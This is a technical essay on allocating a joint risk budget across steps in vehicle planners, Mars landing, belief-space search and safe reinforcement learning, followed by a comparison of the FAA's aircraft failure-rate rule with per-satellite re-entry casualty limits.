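The alternative is to optimise the shares and the plan together, as the obstacle planner does. Ono and colleagues describe how Blackmore and Ono did this in 2009 with an interior-point method, a standard technique for convex problems. In the race with the hairpin and the bend, this method would find the 1.86% and 0.14% shares directly.

Ono and Williams prove that the outer problem is convex when the system is linear, the disturbances are Gaussian, the cost is convex and Δ is at most 50%, so the direct method can guarantee the best allocation under these conditions. The proof uses any two allocations, the best plan for each, and the plan halfway between those two plans. Because the safety margin is convex in the share, the margin for the average share is no wider than the average of the two margins, so the halfway plan satisfies the halfway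 allocation. Because the cost is convex, its cost is no more than the average cost of the other two plans. An allocation that no small change can improve is therefore the best of all. The iterative algorithm can still miss this allocation because its transfers do not include every small change.

"Best" here means best among plans whose individual risks sum to at most Δ, so neither method recovers the loss from Boole's inequality.

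Without those conditions the guarantee can fail. An earlier report on the same approach, *Two-stage Optimization Approach to Robust Model Predictive Control with a Joint Chance Constraint*, describes the choice of shares as nonconvex in general. Obstacles make the choice of path nonconvex too, because a path halfway between one that passes an obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right may go through it. The obstacle planner therefore needs a branch-and-bound search. In *Chance constrained finite horizon optimal control with nonconvex constraints*, Ono, Blackmore and Williams (2010) typically made such a search 10 to 20 times faster by first solving a simpler problem that gives a lower bound on the objective value for each group of paths.

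The iterative algorithm remains useful because, as Ayton and Levine point out, it works with any solver that can find the best plan for fixed shares. The direct method needs a solver that can also handle the inverse Gaussian function that turns shares into margins.

Later controllers have also made the shares part of the optimisation. Li, Simpson-Porco and Smith (2023), in *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC*, do this with a controller that learns from measurements instead of starting with a model, and test it on a simulated power converter. Each moment has its own risk limit, which covers all the conditions at that moment jointly, like the hourly limit at the dams.

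### Tests on 237 random problems

Ono and Williams tested their algorithm on a vehicle that moves along a line for ten time steps. At each step, its position had to stay between randomly generated upper and lower bounds. The probability of violating at least one of the 20 bounds could be at most 5%, and the objective was to minimize total control effort. They estimated the true failure rate of each plan from 10,000 simulated runs. The table gives averages over 237 problems.

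| Method | Cost | Computing time | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative risk allocation | 0.0906 | 0.33 s | 3.78% |
| Subgradient method, shrinking steps | 0.0978 | 26.4 s | 1.83% |
| Subgradient method, constant steps | 0.0957 | 30.7 s | 30.6% (as printed) |
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 0.3502 | 0.05 s | below 0.001% |
| Particle Control | 0.0959 | 212.2 s | 2.81% |

The subgradient method works on the same outer problem, but calculates how the cost responds to each share and adjusts the shares accordingly. The printed failure rate of 30.6% is probably a misprint for 3.06%, since shares that sum to at most 5% cannot allow a failure rate of 30%. Ellipsoidal relaxation is an older method that replaces the joint limit with a much stricter condition. It was the fastest of the five, but its plans had almost four times the cost of those from iterative risk allocation. Particle Control, the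 sampling method from the obstacle experiment, took more than 600 times as long as iterative risk allocation and produced plans with a slightly higher cost.

The comparison with the subgradient method is the best evidence that stopping early does little harm. With steps that shrink at the right rate, the subgradient method is guaranteed to approach the optimum, but after 300 rounds its plans still had a higher average cost than those of the iterative algorithm. The iterative algorithm did worse than both versions of the subgradient method in only a few problems, and the difference in cost was less than 0.01. The largest difference in the other direction was 0.08, but even 0.01 is about a tenth of the average cost. Because the subgradient method had not finished, its results can't be used to measure how far either method was from the true optimum.

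On average, the iterative algorithm left 1.22 percentage points of the 5% limit unused. Part of this is probably overlap between violations at successive steps, and part may be risk the algorithm had not yet moved. The paper does not separate the two. It also omits the most natural comparison, a planner that uses Boole's inequality and keeps equal shares, so its table does not show how much the reallocation itself saved.

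### Choosing the shares and the feedback at the same time

In these tests, the planner could not change the feedback that corrects the vehicle's errors. Stronger feedback narrows the safety margins but takes more control effort. If the planner chooses both the feedback and the risk shares, each margin becomes a product of two unknowns, the standard deviation and the factor set by the share. The problem is then no longer convex, even when every share is below 50%.

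*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) uses an iterative two-stage algorithm for this kind of problem. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, object that methods of this type hold one set of unknowns fixed while improving the other, and might not reach even a local optimum. This also happens with fixed feedback in the race with the hairpin and the bend, where the algorithm stops at an allocation that a small transfer of risk would improve.

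Their controller chooses from 125 precomputed feedback rules. Once it picks a rule, the standard deviation at each limit is known, and the remaining problem is convex apart from the inverse Gaussian function. They replace that function with a close approximation that fast solvers can handle and that errs towards wider margins. A branch-and-bound search then finds the best rule, plan and risk shares together, usually without solving the problem for all 125 rules.

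The controller does this online, while the vehicle is moving. It plans ten steps ahead, carries out only the first, measures where the vehicle is and plans again.

In the simulations, a vehicle had to reach a target area while staying inside a four-sided region, with or without an obstacle. The risk shares for the region and the obstacle could total at most 15%. Each limit on the controls and on arrival at the target had a separate fixed risk of 1%. As printed, the formula lets each side of the region use a time step's whole share but counts that share only once in the total. The total therefore guarantees the 15% limit only if the vehicle is never at much risk from more than one side at a time.

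This controller's objective penalizes the risk shares as well as the control effort, so unlike the obstacle planner, it benefits from keeping risk below the limit. When Marques Barbosa and Löfberg raised the penalty weight on the shares from 1 to 10, the vehicle took a longer path that kept farther from the obstacle.

The simulations also show why feedback is hard to choose. In one comparison, the rule with the weakest feedback had the worst objective value, even though each correction was small. The vehicle's position was so uncertain that the planned path needed more control effort to stay within the limits. In another, the worst rule had very strong feedback in one direction and used too much control effort.

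The table below gives the average time per decision for three versions of the approximation. The last row shows the time for solving the problem separately for each of the 125 rules.

| Method | No obstacle | One obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse version | 0.31 s | 0.35 s |
| Logarithm version | 0.38 s | 4.90 s |
| Square-root version | 0.73 s | 9.20 s |
| Every rule separately | 1.40 s | 224 s |

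With an obstacle, the inverse version was about 650 times faster than trying every rule. But these averages come from a single simulated trip in each case, and the model's time step is 0.1. If that is in seconds, even the fastest version takes about three times as long as the interval between decisions. The experiment also doesn't compare cost and failure rates with those of a simpler controller that keeps equal shares or one feedback rule. It therefore mainly shows that the combined problem can be solved, and how much a vehicle gains from solving it remains unknown.

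### Who bears the risk

All these methods are designed to put risk where it most reduces the cost, such as time, fuel or control effort. The direct method does this exactly, and the iterative algorithm does it approximately. The calculation doesn't include who would be harmed by a violation at each step unless someone adds that information.

Suppose that the three steps in the worked example take an aircraft over three villages, and that a violation at a step endangers the village below. The algorithm takes 0.27 percentage points from the first village's share and 0.24 from the second's, and gives all 0.51 to the third. The first two villages' actual risks were only 0.1% and 0.2%, and they need not fall, because the algorithm took away only allowance that the plan wasn't using. If those risks stay the same and the new plan uses the third village's whole share, that village's risk rises from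 1% to 1.51%, and the expected number of violations per flight rises from 0.013 to 0.0181.

The same thing can happen when several vehicles share one budget. In *Decentralized Chance-constrained Finite-horizon Optimal Control*, Ono and Williams (2010) let each vehicle or other agent decide how much risk to demand at a given price, while a central program adjusts the price. They prove that this process can find the optimal solution. At a common price, the agents that save the most by taking risk demand the most of it, whether the danger falls on their own passengers or on people below.

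A planner can protect particular people and still use this method by capping the share of any one step, or by setting a separate budget for all the steps that endanger the same village. Both are linear conditions on the shares, so the outer problem stays convex if it was convex before. The iterative algorithm would need a small change to stop it from giving more risk to a step or village that has reached its cap. With a cap of 1% for each village, the third village in the example would keep its original share, and the flight's objective value would be the same as before the reallocation.

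## Landing a spacecraft: keeping to one risk budget as the plan is revised

A vehicle that replans on the way has to work out how much of its risk budget is left. Suppose a two-step plan may fail with a probability of at most 2%, and the vehicle has safely completed the first step, which had a 1% chance of failure. The planner can then allow slightly more than a 1% chance of failure at the second step. Allowing only 1%, because the first step used half the budget, would be slightly too strict. Allowing 2% because nothing has gone wrong would exceed the original budget.

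### What is left after a safe step

Let δ₁ be the chance of a violation at step 1, and let δ₂ be the chance of a violation at step 2 if step 1 went safely. (The shares in the earlier examples covered a step's risk over all runs, including runs that had already failed.) A run is bad if step 1 fails, or if step 1 succeeds and step 2 fails, so the joint limit requires

δ₁ + (1 − δ₁)δ₂ ≤ Δ.

Solving for δ₂ gives

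δ₂ ≤ (Δ − δ₁)/(1 − δ₁).

If the total risk limit Δ is 2% and the first step's risk δ₁ is 1%, the second step may fail with probability 0.01/0.99, or about 1.01%, in runs that survive the first. In 10,000 runs, the limit allows 200 failures. The first step causes 100 of them, so another 100 of the remaining 9,900 runs, or about 1.01%, may fail at the second.

Subtracting δ₁ from Δ, in line with Boole's inequality, gives almost the same answer as the exact formula when the risks are small. The difference matters when they are large. If the limit is 50% and step 1 carries a 40% risk, subtraction leaves 10%, but the exact formula leaves 16.7%. In a longer plan, the planner can repeat the calculation after each safe step, using the remaining budget in place of Δ.

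A step's risk still counts against the budget after the vehicle completes the step safely, because the 2% limit covers every run that could follow from the start, including the 1% that fail at step 1. If the planner then allowed 2% at step 2, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 2.98%. The first risk can do no more harm once the step is over, but an engineer who promised 2% for the whole trip still has to count it. Whether past risks should count in a moral decision is a separate question.

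### Starting again with a full budget

If a planner takes a new 2% risk in each of 50 rounds, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Every plan meets its 2% limit, but the limit now applies to each round separately instead of to all 50 together. To keep the total risk at 2%, the planner could take only about 0.04% in each round.

The excess is smaller if the vehicle carries out only the first step of each plan before replanning, as Marques Barbosa and Löfberg's does. If its controller divides a 2% risk budget equally among ten steps, the vehicle takes a 0.2% risk on each step it carries out. After 50 steps the total risk is about 9.5%, almost five times the limit on any single plan.

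Whether this is a fault depends on what the user asked for. Li and colleagues' controller also replans at every step, but they state its risk limit for each time step and make no claim about the whole run. A passenger who wants to limit the risk over the whole flight needs a budget that carries over from one plan to the next.

Carrying over a single number is not always enough, though. Suppose a plan has a joint limit of 1%. The first step carries no risk and shows whether the weather is calm or windy, which are equally likely. Avoiding risk is easy in calm weather and very hard in wind, so the best plan might take no risk in calm weather and 2% in wind, an average of 1%. If the planner replans in calm weather, the vehicle has taken no risk so far, so the planner may use the full 1%. If it also keeps the 2% risk in wind, the average rises to 1.5%. The remaining budget therefore depends on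 both the risk already taken and the risk the plan set aside for outcomes that did not occur.

### Putting a price on risk

One solution is to decide before the start what the vehicle should do in every situation it might reach. Dynamic programming does this by working backwards, finding the best action for every possible state at the last stage, then at the stage before, given what will follow, and so on to the first. The resulting policy is a table that lists an action for each state and stage. During the mission the vehicle only has to look up its action, which suits a spacecraft that has a small computer and can't wait for instructions from Earth. When the Curiosity rover landed on Mars in 2012, the descent took 7 minutes, but a signal took 14 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth.

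Dynamic programming needs a quantity that adds up over the stages, such as fuel or distance. The probability of at least one violation does not add up this way. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) therefore uses Boole's inequality to replace it with the sum of the risks at each stage, which is the expected number of violations.

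They then add the violations to the cost at a price λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and look for the policy that minimises

expected cost + λ × expected number of violations.

For any fixed λ, ordinary dynamic programming finds this policy, and a second backward calculation finds its risk. At the last stage, the remaining risk of a state is 1 if the state violates the condition and 0 otherwise. At each earlier stage, it is the same 1 or 0 plus the average remaining risk of the states that might come next. If the total from the starting point exceeds Δ, the algorithm raises λ, and if the total is below Δ, it lowers λ. Raising λ never increases the risk, so a standard root-finding method can approximate the right value, typically within 10 to 30 attempts.

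This also deals with the problem of calm and windy weather. The penalty for risk is the same in both, so the policy takes risk wherever it saves the most. The risk from the vehicle's current position may rise above or fall below Δ during the mission without any need for correction, because the limit applies to the average over all the ways the mission could have gone from the start.

In the obstacle experiment, a fixed penalty led to very different failure rates from map to map. Here the user sets the failure rate, and the algorithm finds the penalty that produces it.

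### Choosing where to land on Mars

Ono and colleagues tested the method on a simulated landing in East Margaritifer, a real site on Mars. They divided a 2 km by 2 km square into four million cells and used images from orbit to mark the cells that were too steep or rocky to land on. After landing, a rover had to drive to some of nine science targets, and the method tried to minimize the length of the shortest route.

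The lander can correct its course three times. During entry it can move its projected landing point by up to 3,000 m, but with a random error whose standard deviation is about 167 m. The powered descent allows a correction of 20 m, with a much smaller error, and a final manoeuvre to avoid hazards allows 6 m. At each stage the policy accounts for where earlier errors have left the lander.

| Risk limit | Aim near | Calculated risk | Expected drive | Price of a failure |
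|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | target D | 0.990% | 637.81 m | 725 m |
| 0.1% | target E | 0.016% | 644.82 m | 801 m |
| 0.01% | target E | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | 911 m |

Reducing the limit to a hundredth adds less than 8 m to the expected drive, because target E has fewer obstacles nearby and is only slightly less convenient. With a different arrangement of rocks and targets, the same reduction could add far more distance.

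The penalty on risk is in metres because the planner is minimising driving distance. With a penalty of 725 m, the planner accepts up to 7.25 m of extra driving to reduce the risk by one percentage point. The penalty reflects only how much driving the last bit of permitted risk saves at this site. It doesn't measure how bad a crash would be, which has to be considered when setting the risk limit.

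At the 0.1% limit, the policy uses less than a sixth of its risk budget. When the penalty on risk reaches about 800 m, the best aim switches from D to E and the risk drops sharply, so no penalty produces a risk close to 0.1%. The unused budget matters little here, because Ono and colleagues calculate that this policy's expected drive is at most 0.67 m longer than the best possible under their version of the limit.

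A lander could use up the rest of the budget by choosing between policies at random. If it used the 1% policy for D with a probability of 8.6% and the safer policy for E otherwise, its overall risk would be 0.1%, and the expected drive would be about 0.6 m shorter. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016) applies this kind of random choice to a Mars landing, but acknowledges that the chosen policy may break the risk limit once the result of the random draw is known. In this example, a lander that has drawn the policy for D faces a risk of 0.99%.

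### How much Boole's inequality wastes over 50 steps

A landing happens only once, so it is a weak test of Boole's inequality. Ono and colleagues tested the inequality on a vehicle that crosses a map with obstacles in 50 steps. They compared the sum of the risks at each step with the failure rate in 10,000 simulated runs.

| Risk limit | Simulated failure rate | Sum of step risks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.05% | 8.70% |
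| 1% | 0.81% | 0.95% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.09% |

At the 1% limit, the policy leaves 0.05 percentage points unused, and double counting wastes another 0.14. The 0.06% in the last row is less certain because it comes from only six failures in 10,000 runs.

A planner can avoid the double counting by recording in the state whether a violation has already happened and counting only the first one. The expected number of first violations is exactly the joint risk. But later violations then carry no penalty, which is acceptable only if the first one ends the mission anyway. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) also enlarges the state to handle a whole mission, adding a function to ordinary quantities such as position. The paper presents this method mainly as a basis for approximations.

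### Planning with uncertain measurements

The Mars calculation assumes that the lander knows its position exactly at each stage. A vehicle with noisy sensors has only a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Each new measurement changes the belief, so a plan becomes a tree with a branch for each possible measurement.

Santana, Thiebaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, present a search algorithm for this case, called RAO*, and test it on restoring a power supply and on autonomous science missions. It tracks the execution risk of each branch, which is the probability of a violation from that point on. The two-step formula extends to this case. If there is a probability r that the vehicle is already in violation, the execution risk is

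r + (1 − r) × the average execution risk of the branches that follow if it is not.

This counts each failed run once, so it avoids the overestimate that Boole's inequality can introduce. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) expresses the same kind of risk as one minus the expected product of the probabilities of surviving each step.

The full tree is usually too large to explore, so RAO* extends the branches that look most rewarding and discards those that are too risky. For branches it has not explored, it uses an optimistic estimate of the risk. If even that estimate exceeds the limit, no continuation of the branch can meet the limit, and RAO* can safely discard the branch.

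However, because this test is optimistic, an action can pass it and still break the limit, as *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) points out. A planner that runs out of time may then choose that action. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example with a limit of two thirds. The algorithm stops before it has explored one dangerous state and counts that state's risk as zero, so a policy with a true risk of three quarters looks acceptable. Iterative risk allocation has a plan that meets the limit after every round, but a planner that searches a tree needs pessimistic estimates of the unexplored branches to guarantee that its plan does too.

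### What a limit on a learning agent measures

All these planners start with a model of how the vehicle moves. In reinforcement learning, an agent has no such model and learns a policy by trial and error over many attempts, or episodes. Most methods limit an expected total per episode, typically the expected number of violations.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of an agent that has no violations in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. If each violation costs 1 and each episode has 1,000 steps, the agent's values under different limits are as follows.

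| What the limit applies to | Result for this agent |
|---|---|
| Expected violations per episode | 10 |
| Chance of any violation in an episode | 10% |
| Average violations in the worst 10% of episodes | 100 |
| Chance of a violation at each step, if spread evenly | 1% |

The agent easily meets a limit of 25 expected violations, the standard limit in the benchmark that Tetteh and Fleming use. It fails the same limit on its worst episodes and any joint limit below 10%.

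The limits also differ in what can make up for a violation. A limit on the expected total lets a low amount at one step offset a high amount at another. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) studies limits on every step, which rule this out. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a standard looser than either, called cancel safety, which lets extra caution in one episode offset a violation in another.

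### Teaching a robot with a joint limit

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to limit the probability of any violation in an episode. When they used that limit directly, learning tended to stall. They suggest the cause may be a sparse signal, since each episode gives only a single yes or no. They used Boole's inequality instead, counting each unsafe step as one violation and dividing the limit δ equally among the steps. Only the total has to stay within δ, so a safe step can offset a risky one, and the agent gets a signal at every step.

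Researchers trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl. With the same reward, their method produced fewer episodes containing a safety violation than PPO, a standard learning method, did without a safety limit. The policies also worked on a real robot. But PPO with a penalty for unsafe states did about as well on squatting once the researchers had found the right penalty, which varied greatly from task to task.

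Discounting weakens the guarantee. Learning algorithms usually give later steps less weight, multiplying it at each step by a discount factor slightly below 1. Mestres and colleagues found that this worked better in practice, and they prove that the joint limit still holds apart from an excess that disappears as the factor approaches 1. The excess can be large in a long episode. Their humanoid makes 500 decisions in ten seconds. With a 1% limit and a discount factor of 0.999, their formula guarantees that the risk of a violation is at most about 1.3%. With 0.99, the value that Tetteh and Fleming use in their own method, the guaranteed bound would be about 30%, because a violation near the end of the episode has less than a hundredth of the weight of one at the start. Mestres and colleagues show how to restore the guarantee by reducing the allowance, which makes the limit more conservative.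 They acknowledge that their experiments do not meet some of the assumptions behind their proofs.

### Testing average limits against the worst episodes

Tetteh and Fleming trained agents with five standard methods that limit the expected cost to 25, then ran each finished policy for 100 episodes. In the task below, a simulated robot has to reach a series of goals without entering hazardous areas. The figures are averages over three or four training runs.

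| Method | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO met the limit on average, but it earned little reward, and its worst episodes still reached more than five times the limit. The other four methods were designed to meet the average limit but did not, so their results cannot show what would happen if an agent met it and still did the task well.

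The researchers then tried four stricter designs in 38 training runs on this task and a similar one. In one design, the agent can see what fraction of its budget is left. The fraction starts at 1 and falls by 1/25 with each unit of cost, and once it is negative, a penalty replaces the reward. None of the designs brought the worst episodes within the limit. As the constraints became stricter, the reward fell towards zero, while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. Each setting had only one training run, but the failure was consistent across settings.

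Simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit did much better. On three of four such tasks, Tetteh and Fleming's method kept the average of the worst tenth within 25 in every training run. Standard methods could also do this when trained with a lower expected limit, although the researchers tried each setting only once. They observe that the worst episodes were controllable only where an agent could often be safe and earn a high reward in the same episode. A robot can usually obey a speed limit by slowing down, but hazards may lie on the way to the goal, and an agent that has not learned a safe way to continue gains little from knowing how much budget remains.

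The budget in this design also differs from a risk budget because it falls only when a violation happens. This suits a limit on the number of violations. With a 2% limit on the chance of any violation, the budget would still be full after every safe step, so the agent would in effect start each step with the full 2% again.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) partly avoids this by counting near misses against the budget. Its program checks each action of a simulated car before the car carries it out. Each action gets a risk score based on how close it brings the car to other vehicles. The limit on that score is the remaining budget divided by the number of remaining steps. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1. If the first 50 steps use 8 units, it falls to 0.04, and if they use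 none, it rises to 0.2. The program tightens the limit further in dense or changing traffic and replaces any action that exceeds it. As long as a sufficiently safe action is always available, the total score cannot exceed the budget.

In four driving tasks, each with four levels of change in the traffic, the program reduced the agent's average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The experiment compared the agent only with and without the program. A check with a fixed limit might have prevented as many collisions, so the experiment does not show how much tracking the budget helped.

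## Aircraft failures and falling satellites: two public safety rules

Public safety regulators also have to choose between limiting each risk and limiting the total, and they need a rule that many companies can follow and officials can check. For aircraft, US regulators began with a limit on all dangerous system failures combined and divided it into equal limits for single failures. For satellites that fall back to Earth, they instead limited the risk of each satellite, and the number of satellites then grew.

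### One in a billion per flight hour

Section 25.1309 of the US federal rules requires every catastrophic failure condition in a large aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable". A condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The current guidance from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is *System Design and Analysis* (2024). It interprets "extremely improbable" as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

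The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly attributed a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. It concluded that all catastrophic system failures together should have a probability of at most one in ten million per flight hour. Checking this directly would have meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which the FAA calls onerous and somewhat impractical. The British authority instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

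10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

This is a uniform risk allocation with Δ = 10⁻⁷ and n = 100. By Boole's inequality, an aircraft with at most 100 such conditions meets the total if each condition meets its own limit. The older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, explains that the total is split because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets it until engineers have analysed all the systems together. It also describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary.

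The equal split is as rigid as the fixed shares in the obstacle experiment. Iterative risk allocation could move unused risk from other conditions to one that exceeds its limit, but a manufacturer would then need the combined analysis that the British authority wanted to avoid.

The total could also be higher, because the FAA may accept a calculated probability of up to three in a billion as "on the order of" one in a billion. If all 100 conditions used this tolerance, the total could triple.

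### More than 100 conditions, and shared causes

An aircraft with 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, would also reach three times the total. The rule does not tighten the limit as the count rises, although the FAA notes that designers of later aircraft added more safety-critical functions.

The FAA has kept its figures, which it doesn't present as goals for the accident rate, because aircraft designed with them and other safeguards have had an acceptable record in service. That record is better evidence than the assumed 100 catastrophic conditions, at least for aircraft that resemble earlier ones, but it is less informative about new kinds. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator plans to apply the same limit to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas. If such an aircraft had only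 20 catastrophic conditions, the limit would imply a total of two in a hundred million per flight hour, five times stricter than the Concorde target.

Shared causes can make the total lower or higher than the calculation suggests. The total is lower if one fault sets off two catastrophic conditions, because Boole's inequality counts that fault twice. But designers rely on backups, and a shared cause can disable a system and its backup together, which makes a single condition far more likely than it looks.

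Suppose an aircraft has two power supplies and losing both is catastrophic. Each has a one in 100,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in ten billion, a tenth of the limit. Now suppose there is also a one in ten million chance that a fluid leak disables both at once. This raises the risk of losing both to about one in ten million, which is a hundred times the limit and would use up the whole allowance for all 100 conditions.

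Boole's inequality doesn't help here, because the error is in the probability of an individual condition, which the inequality takes as given. The FAA deals with the problem mainly through a non-numerical requirement that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, almost regardless of how unlikely the failure is. It counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The designer would therefore have to protect at least one power supply from the leak. The FAA also asks engineers to look for equipment installed close together, outside events such as fires and bird strikes, and design or maintenance errors that could affect several parts at once.

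### One in 10,000 for each satellite

When a satellite re-enters the atmosphere without control over where it comes down, some pieces may reach the ground. In 2001 the US government adopted a guideline that the risk of a re-entry injuring or killing someone should be below one in 10,000, and it kept that figure when it revised its practices in 2019. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites, wrote the same limit for each individual spacecraft into part 25 of its rules.

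If each re-entry is exactly at this limit, 10,000 re-entries produce 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 expected casualty. Unlike the aircraft limit, which came with an assumed number of conditions, the satellite limit has no assumed number of satellites. The Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, has pointed out that the international guidelines and standards were written when their drafters expected much less traffic.

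The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023) estimates the risk to people on the ground by 2035. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research group, made the calculation for the FAA, assuming that operators would complete 12 large constellations proposed by March 2021, with 54,902 satellites in orbit. About 9,800 satellites would re-enter each year, and 28,000 dangerous fragments would survive. The expected number of casualties would be about 0.6 a year, compared with 0.072 for all falling space objects in 2021.

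Dividing 0.6 by 9,800 gives an average of about 0.6 in 10,000 per satellite, which is within the limit. The total could therefore reach 0.6 even if every operator obeyed the rule.

### SpaceX's objections

More than 85% of the estimated risk came from Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation. The Aerospace Corporation assumed that each satellite would leave three dangerous fragments of about 300 grams. SpaceX had told the FCC in 2021 that its satellites burn up completely and pose no risk to people on the ground, and the FCC had accepted this. SpaceX said the FAA's report contained "egregious errors" (WKMG, *FAA warning falling SpaceX satellites will soon pose fatal risk for earthlings*, 2023) and asked regulators to correct it (Wattles, *SpaceX fires back at FAA report*, 2023). According to KTVZ, the Aerospace Corporation replied that it had used projections from 2021 and was reviewing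 the data with SpaceX and others.

The FAA had acknowledged the disagreement in its report, writing that the increase over the current risk would be minimal if SpaceX is right. Removing Starlink's 85% would indeed leave about 0.09 expected casualties a year, slightly more than in 2021. Whether SpaceX is right depends on what survives re-entry. A separate assessment, the Aerospace Corporation's *Large Constellation Disposal Hazards*, gives a lower figure than the FAA's, up to one casualty every ten years, and notes that there is little hard data on surviving debris.

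A limit on each satellite makes it less urgent to settle how much debris Starlink satellites leave, because they meet the limit whether they leave none or as much as the FAA assumed. Under a limit on the constellation's total, the amount of debris could determine whether SpaceX may launch more satellites.

### Expected casualties and the chance of an accident

WKMG reported the estimate as a greater than 60% chance that a falling Starlink satellite would kill someone. The FAA made a similar mistake in its own report by treating 0.61 expected casualties a year as a 61% chance of a death. If casualties occur singly and independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.61), or about 46%. The expected number is only an upper bound on that chance, by Boole's inequality, and it counts injuries as well as deaths. The same shortcut made little difference for 2021, because 0.072 expected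 casualties correspond to a chance of about 7%.

The two measures differ most when one accident can hurt many people. The FAA's report gives a probability of 0.0007 that falling debris would bring down an aircraft in 2035. With an average of 120 people on board, that is 0.084 expected casualties. A casualty on the ground would be about 650 times as likely as the loss of an aircraft, but expected casualties on the ground would be only about seven times those from aircraft.

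The aircraft rule counts failures and the satellite rule counts people.

| | Aircraft systems | Satellite re-entry |
|---|---|---|
| Item | one catastrophic failure condition | one satellite |
| Quantity limited | average probability per flight hour | casualty risk per re-entry |
| Limit for each item | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Assumed number of items | 100 | none |
| Total behind the limit | 1 in 10,000,000 per flight hour | none |

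For a single satellite, the chance of a casualty and the expected number of casualties are almost equal, so it hardly matters which one the limit refers to. The aircraft limit is the same whether 50 or 500 people are on board.

The total behind the aircraft limit covers all the failure conditions jointly but each hour of flight separately, like the hourly limit at the four dams. Suppose all the aircraft of one type fly 50 million hours over their working lives. At the limit, each condition is expected to occur 0.05 times, which fits the FAA's aim that no such condition should occur during the life of the type. But 100 conditions at the limit would together be expected to occur five times. If airlines fly twice as many hours, the expected number doubles, even though every aircraft still complies.

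The FAA does prevent one way of diluting risk over time. A failure that matters only during landing would look ten times rarer per hour on a ten-hour flight than on a one-hour flight. For such failures, engineers must therefore apply the limit to the probability per flight, as if the flight lasted one hour.

### How US regulators treat the total for a constellation

The government's 2019 practices advise operators of large constellations to limit the cumulative casualty risk, but the FAA's account of them gives no numerical limit. The FCC asked for comments on casualty risk in a further notice in the Federal Register (2020), including whether to consider a whole system's total risk. As of the FAA's 2023 report, the FCC still regulated each spacecraft separately.

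The FAA, too, reviews the safety of each launch separately, even when a licence covers several, although its environmental reviews consider cumulative effects. It told Congress that it could address the total risk from re-entering satellites through new rules, but would not do so if the FCC began to regulate that risk. In January 2026 it withdrew a narrower proposal that would have required companies to dispose of spent rocket stages, SatNews (2026) reported. The FAA said in its withdrawal notice that the matter needed further study, according to FOD News' *FAA Kills Proposed Rule Requiring Rocket Upper Stages to Deorbit*.

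In July 2026 the FCC adopted new licensing rules to replace part 25 (*Space Modernization for the 21st Century*, 2026). Under these rules, the FCC presumes that a compliant application is in the public interest and may grant a conditional licence before the orbital debris review is complete. The FCC is also inviting comments on further debris rules.

### Reasons for each kind of limit

A limit on each satellite is easy to administer. An official can check one design without knowing what other companies will launch, and an operator knows in advance what requirement it must meet. This suits the FCC's new approach, which one commissioner praised for replacing "fuzzy standards" with clear rules.

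An annual limit on the total would need rules for sharing it. The FAA asks whether the first applicants should be allowed to use up the budget, or whether every applicant in a given year should get an equal share. The first option could leave nothing for a later company whose satellites are just as safe. The second would give a company with ten satellites the same allowance as one with 10,000. Regulators would also have to decide whether a satellite counts in the year of its launch or the year of its re-entry, which may be hard to predict. The FAA has no authority over foreign companies' launches from other countries, so its limit might cover only half of a constellation.

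Operators' positions largely follow their interests. In filings on orbital debris, Eutelsat, SES and Viasat supported some kind of aggregate measure, while SpaceX, Amazon and Telesat opposed it, according to SpaceNews. Amazon argued that satellites divided among several constellations are probably more dangerous than the same number in one. That is plausible for collisions in orbit, since a single operator can coordinate its own satellites. The argument is weak for debris that reaches the ground, because identical satellites create the same expected casualties whoever owns them. Setting a separate cap for each constellation does have a weakness, though, because a company could increase its total allowance by dividing its satellites among several licences.

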